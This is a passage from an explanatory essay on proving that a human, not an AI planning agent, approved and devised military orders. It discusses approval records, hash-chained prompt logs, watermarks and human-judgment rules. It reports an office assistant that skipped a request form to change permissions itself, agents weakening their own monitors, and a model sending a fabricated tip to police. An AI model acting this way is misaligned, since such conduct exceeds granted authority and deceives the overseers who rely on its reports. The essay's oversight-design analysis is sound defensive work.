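Even a perfect presence test establishes only that a person took part at the moment of signing. That person may not be the device's owner, since the WebAuthn standard notes that several people can share one device. The test also cannot distinguish a commander who approved a program's plan unread from one who devised his own, because both touch the key in the same way.

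### Records of who approved what

A signature covers the text of an order, while an approval record also covers who approved it, in what role, when, and after seeing what. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* explains why such records need to be narrow. Its author was testing an AI office assistant that could file requests for access to data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and within seconds tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to.

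The article's remedy is a record that names the agent, the user, the resource and one permitted action. It expires if unused, and the receiving system accepts it only once. For the bridge order, the record could name the planning agent, the commander, the digest of the text and the permitted action, sending that text to that company before 2200. The record would not match an altered text, and the system would ignore a second copy of the order.

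The article adds that a confirmation is worthless if the agent can press the approve button itself, so risky actions should require a passkey tap or a live biometric check. The record should also state what the user saw. This is harder than it sounds, because the software that draws the screen usually writes the record too. At Bybit, such a record would probably have described the routine transfer the executives saw.

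The time of approval should come from an independent clock, since a computer's owner can set its clock to any time. A timestamping service provides one by signing the digest together with its own time. A timestamp of 2140 is good evidence that the text existed by then. If the record also shows that the commander opened the file at 2111, he had it open for 29 minutes, but he may not have spent that time reading it.

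Asking for approval more often can make each approval weaker evidence that a human decided. NIST's August post warns that agents that prompt users too often cause the same fatigue as floods of login requests. It mentions "flight plans" as one possible remedy, in which the user approves a set of actions in advance and the agent carries them out. A commander could approve one movement plan for five companies and let the agent write the five orders. With one document to read instead of five, he could read it properly, but he would not see the exact words sent to the company near the bridge.

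### Logs of drafts and prompts

Drafts and prompts (the instructions people type into an AI system) are the most direct evidence of who devised an order. If the commander's first prompt was "write an order for A Company to move to the bridge at 0415 by the north road", he had devised the plan before the program wrote anything. If it was "what should we do about the bridge?", the program probably came up with much of the plan.

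A log like this is useful only if nobody can rewrite it afterwards. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's digest also depends on the previous entry's digest. For example, a toy formula could multiply the previous digest by 3, add a number that stands for the new entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Number | Digest | Digest if someone later changes the first entry to 20 |
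|---|---|---|---|
| The program proposes a move at 0400 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| The commander changes the time to 0415 | 45 | 81 | 8 |
| The commander approves | 8 | 57 | 32 |

If the battalion sends the last digest, 57, to brigade that night, it cannot quietly change the first entry a month later, because the altered log would end in 32. Real digests are far longer, so nobody could adjust the other entries to reproduce the original last digest. Deleting an entry would also change the last digest.

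The log also has to be out of the agent's reach. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises that the receiving system should write its own log and that investigators should treat an agent's account of itself as a claim. He reports that agents have weakened their own monitors. He also cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which by Anthropic's account went undetected for 72 days. An army that took that long to discover a false order would have learned of it far too late. His company's business gives him a reason to stress the danger, but the advice is sound.

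A hash chain protects entries only after someone has made them, so it cannot fill in a step that nobody recorded. If a captain asks a chatbot on another computer for a plan and then types it into the official system, the log will show the captain as its author. The commander may have got his idea from a briefing that a program wrote. If an agent is working inside the commander's session, even the prompts may not have been written by a person.

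A complete log would contain the plans the commander rejected and the intelligence behind them, so a battalion would not want to send it to a company that the enemy might overrun. The log is therefore more useful to an inspector than to the company that has to act on the order. Officers who know inspectors will read every prompt may also ask fewer questions or ask them elsewhere.

### Watermarks in generated text

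A watermark might seem to avoid these problems because the evidence is in the words themselves. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. The division changes from word to word. The model leans toward green words, while a person who does not know the key uses them about half the time. Anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate

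z = 2(g − ½)√T

Here T is the number of words, g is the share of them that are green, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds chance. A human text reaches z = 4 about once in 30,000 cases. The length of text needed depends on how strongly the model is biased toward green words.

| Share of green words | Words needed to reach z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 75% | 64 |
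| 60% | 400 |

These figures apply only if the model had a real choice at every word, which it seldom has in formulaic text. In "Move to the bridge at 0415", the plan fixes the action, the place and the time, and the format fixes most of the rest. If the model can choose only whether to include "the", a person would make the green choice half the time, so the watermark is almost no evidence. Forcing more green words into the order would change what it directs.

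A long operation order has hundreds of open word choices in its background paragraphs and annexes, so it could well carry a detectable watermark. The watermark would be evidence only about the wording, and an officer who rewrote a program's plan would mostly remove the mark. The absence of a watermark proves very little, because many models don't add one and the force may not have the keys for those that do.

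### Rules that require human judgment

Governments also promise that humans will decide. The Department of Defense's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose January 2023 edition replaced one from 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

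The directive does not define a minimum amount of judgment, and the appropriate level can differ from one weapon to another. It covers weapon systems that select or engage targets, so it does not apply to a program that recommends moving a company to the bridge. The department can revise the directive without asking Congress, so anyone who relies on it should check that the 2023 edition still applies.

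The rules on nuclear weapons are firmer in tone. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of that decision. The following month, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defense act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The statement also mentions validating communications from command authorities, which is close to what a missile crew does with its sealed card.

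The Lima statement is not a treaty and contains no means of verification, and the American commitments give a crew nothing new to check. All of these rules bind the organization that sends the order. They probably make it more likely that a human decided, and they give inspectors and courts a standard to apply afterwards. But a missile crew or a company commander sees the same codes or signature whether or not the headquarters obeyed the rule.

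A company can check whether a rule requiring a human decision was followed only if the rule changes the message it receives. A force could program its message system to release an order only with a record of human approval, and program the company's computer to reject any order without one.

### One order with all the measures

Suppose the battalion adopts such a rule for its order to move to the bridge. This design is invented, and the times are estimates.

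1. Before opening the planning program, the commander writes two sentences on what he wants the company to do and why. He signs them, and their digest becomes the first entry in the log. (3 minutes)
2. The planning agent proposes three options under its own key. The log records its key, the commander's prompts and the options. The agent has no permission to release orders.
3. The commander chooses an option, changes the start time from 0400 to 0415 and reads the finished text. This is ordinary work, so it adds nothing to the total.
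4. A second officer plots the route and times on a map that the program does not supply. If he agrees, he signs. (5 minutes)
5. The commander's signing device has its own small screen, which shows the company, the action, the place and the time. He compares these with his two sentences, enters his PIN and touches the device. (2 minutes)
6. The signed package contains the order, the time of approval, an expiry time, the agent's name and the log's last digest. Brigade receives a copy of that digest.
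7. The company's computer checks the signatures, the flags, the times and the revocation list, and displays "program proposed, commander amended and approved, second officer agreed". (a few seconds)

The commander's two sentences are unusual because they record what he thought before he saw the program's options, so a later reader can compare them with the order. If he wrote "take the bridge before dawn so that brigade can cross" and the order sends the company to the bridge, the goal was probably his and the route was the program's. If the order sends the company somewhere else, an inspector should ask why.

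| Question | What the company can now tell | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender hold the current secret? | Yes | Nobody has stolen the keys or the authority's own key |
| Did the text arrive unaltered? | Yes | The company's own computer is sound |
| Is it fresh? | Yes, from the signed times | The clocks are right |
| Is the sender entitled to give this order? | Yes, if the commander's certificate matches the company's list of superiors | The list is current |
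| Did an authorized person approve this text? | Very probably, and a second officer agreed | The commander used his own device and read more than its small screen |
| Who conceived it? | It has the headquarters' signed account | The account is complete and honest |

The full procedure adds 10 minutes of work per order, split evenly between the commander and the second officer. That is tolerable for an attack planned the day before, but doing this for all 50 orders of a busy night would take more than eight hours. The procedure would have to be limited to orders whose consequences are hard to undo, such as an attack or a withdrawal.

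The package also takes time to send. Its three signatures, from the agent and both officers, would take about 46 seconds over a 2,400-bit-per-second link with ML-DSA-87, and about a second with elliptic-curve keys. A company that has only a voice radio cannot check any of them. It would have to rely on the code table and the read-back, and trust the battalion's operator to read out the summary honestly.

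Urgent orders are the design's weakest point. A company under fire cannot wait 10 minutes, so the battalion needs a short form that skips the two sentences and the second officer. A rushed officer, an intruder or an agent could then mark any order urgent. The battalion could limit this abuse by requiring the commander's touch even on the short form and reviewing every urgent order the next morning. The review might catch the abuse, but only after the company had moved.

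For the rest, brigade could audit a random tenth of the logs. If a staff evaded the procedure on 20 orders, the audit would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. The inspector would still have to notice something wrong, which is difficult because a competent false entry looks like a true one. Interviewing the officers separately, with the kind of questions asked in a backbrief, would help.

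An audit cannot show what happened before the first entry. The commander may have asked a chatbot on his own phone before he wrote his two sentences, or based them on a summary of the night's reports that left out the enemy's tanks. A planning agent could also offer one workable option beside two poor ones, and the log would still record the commander's choice as free.
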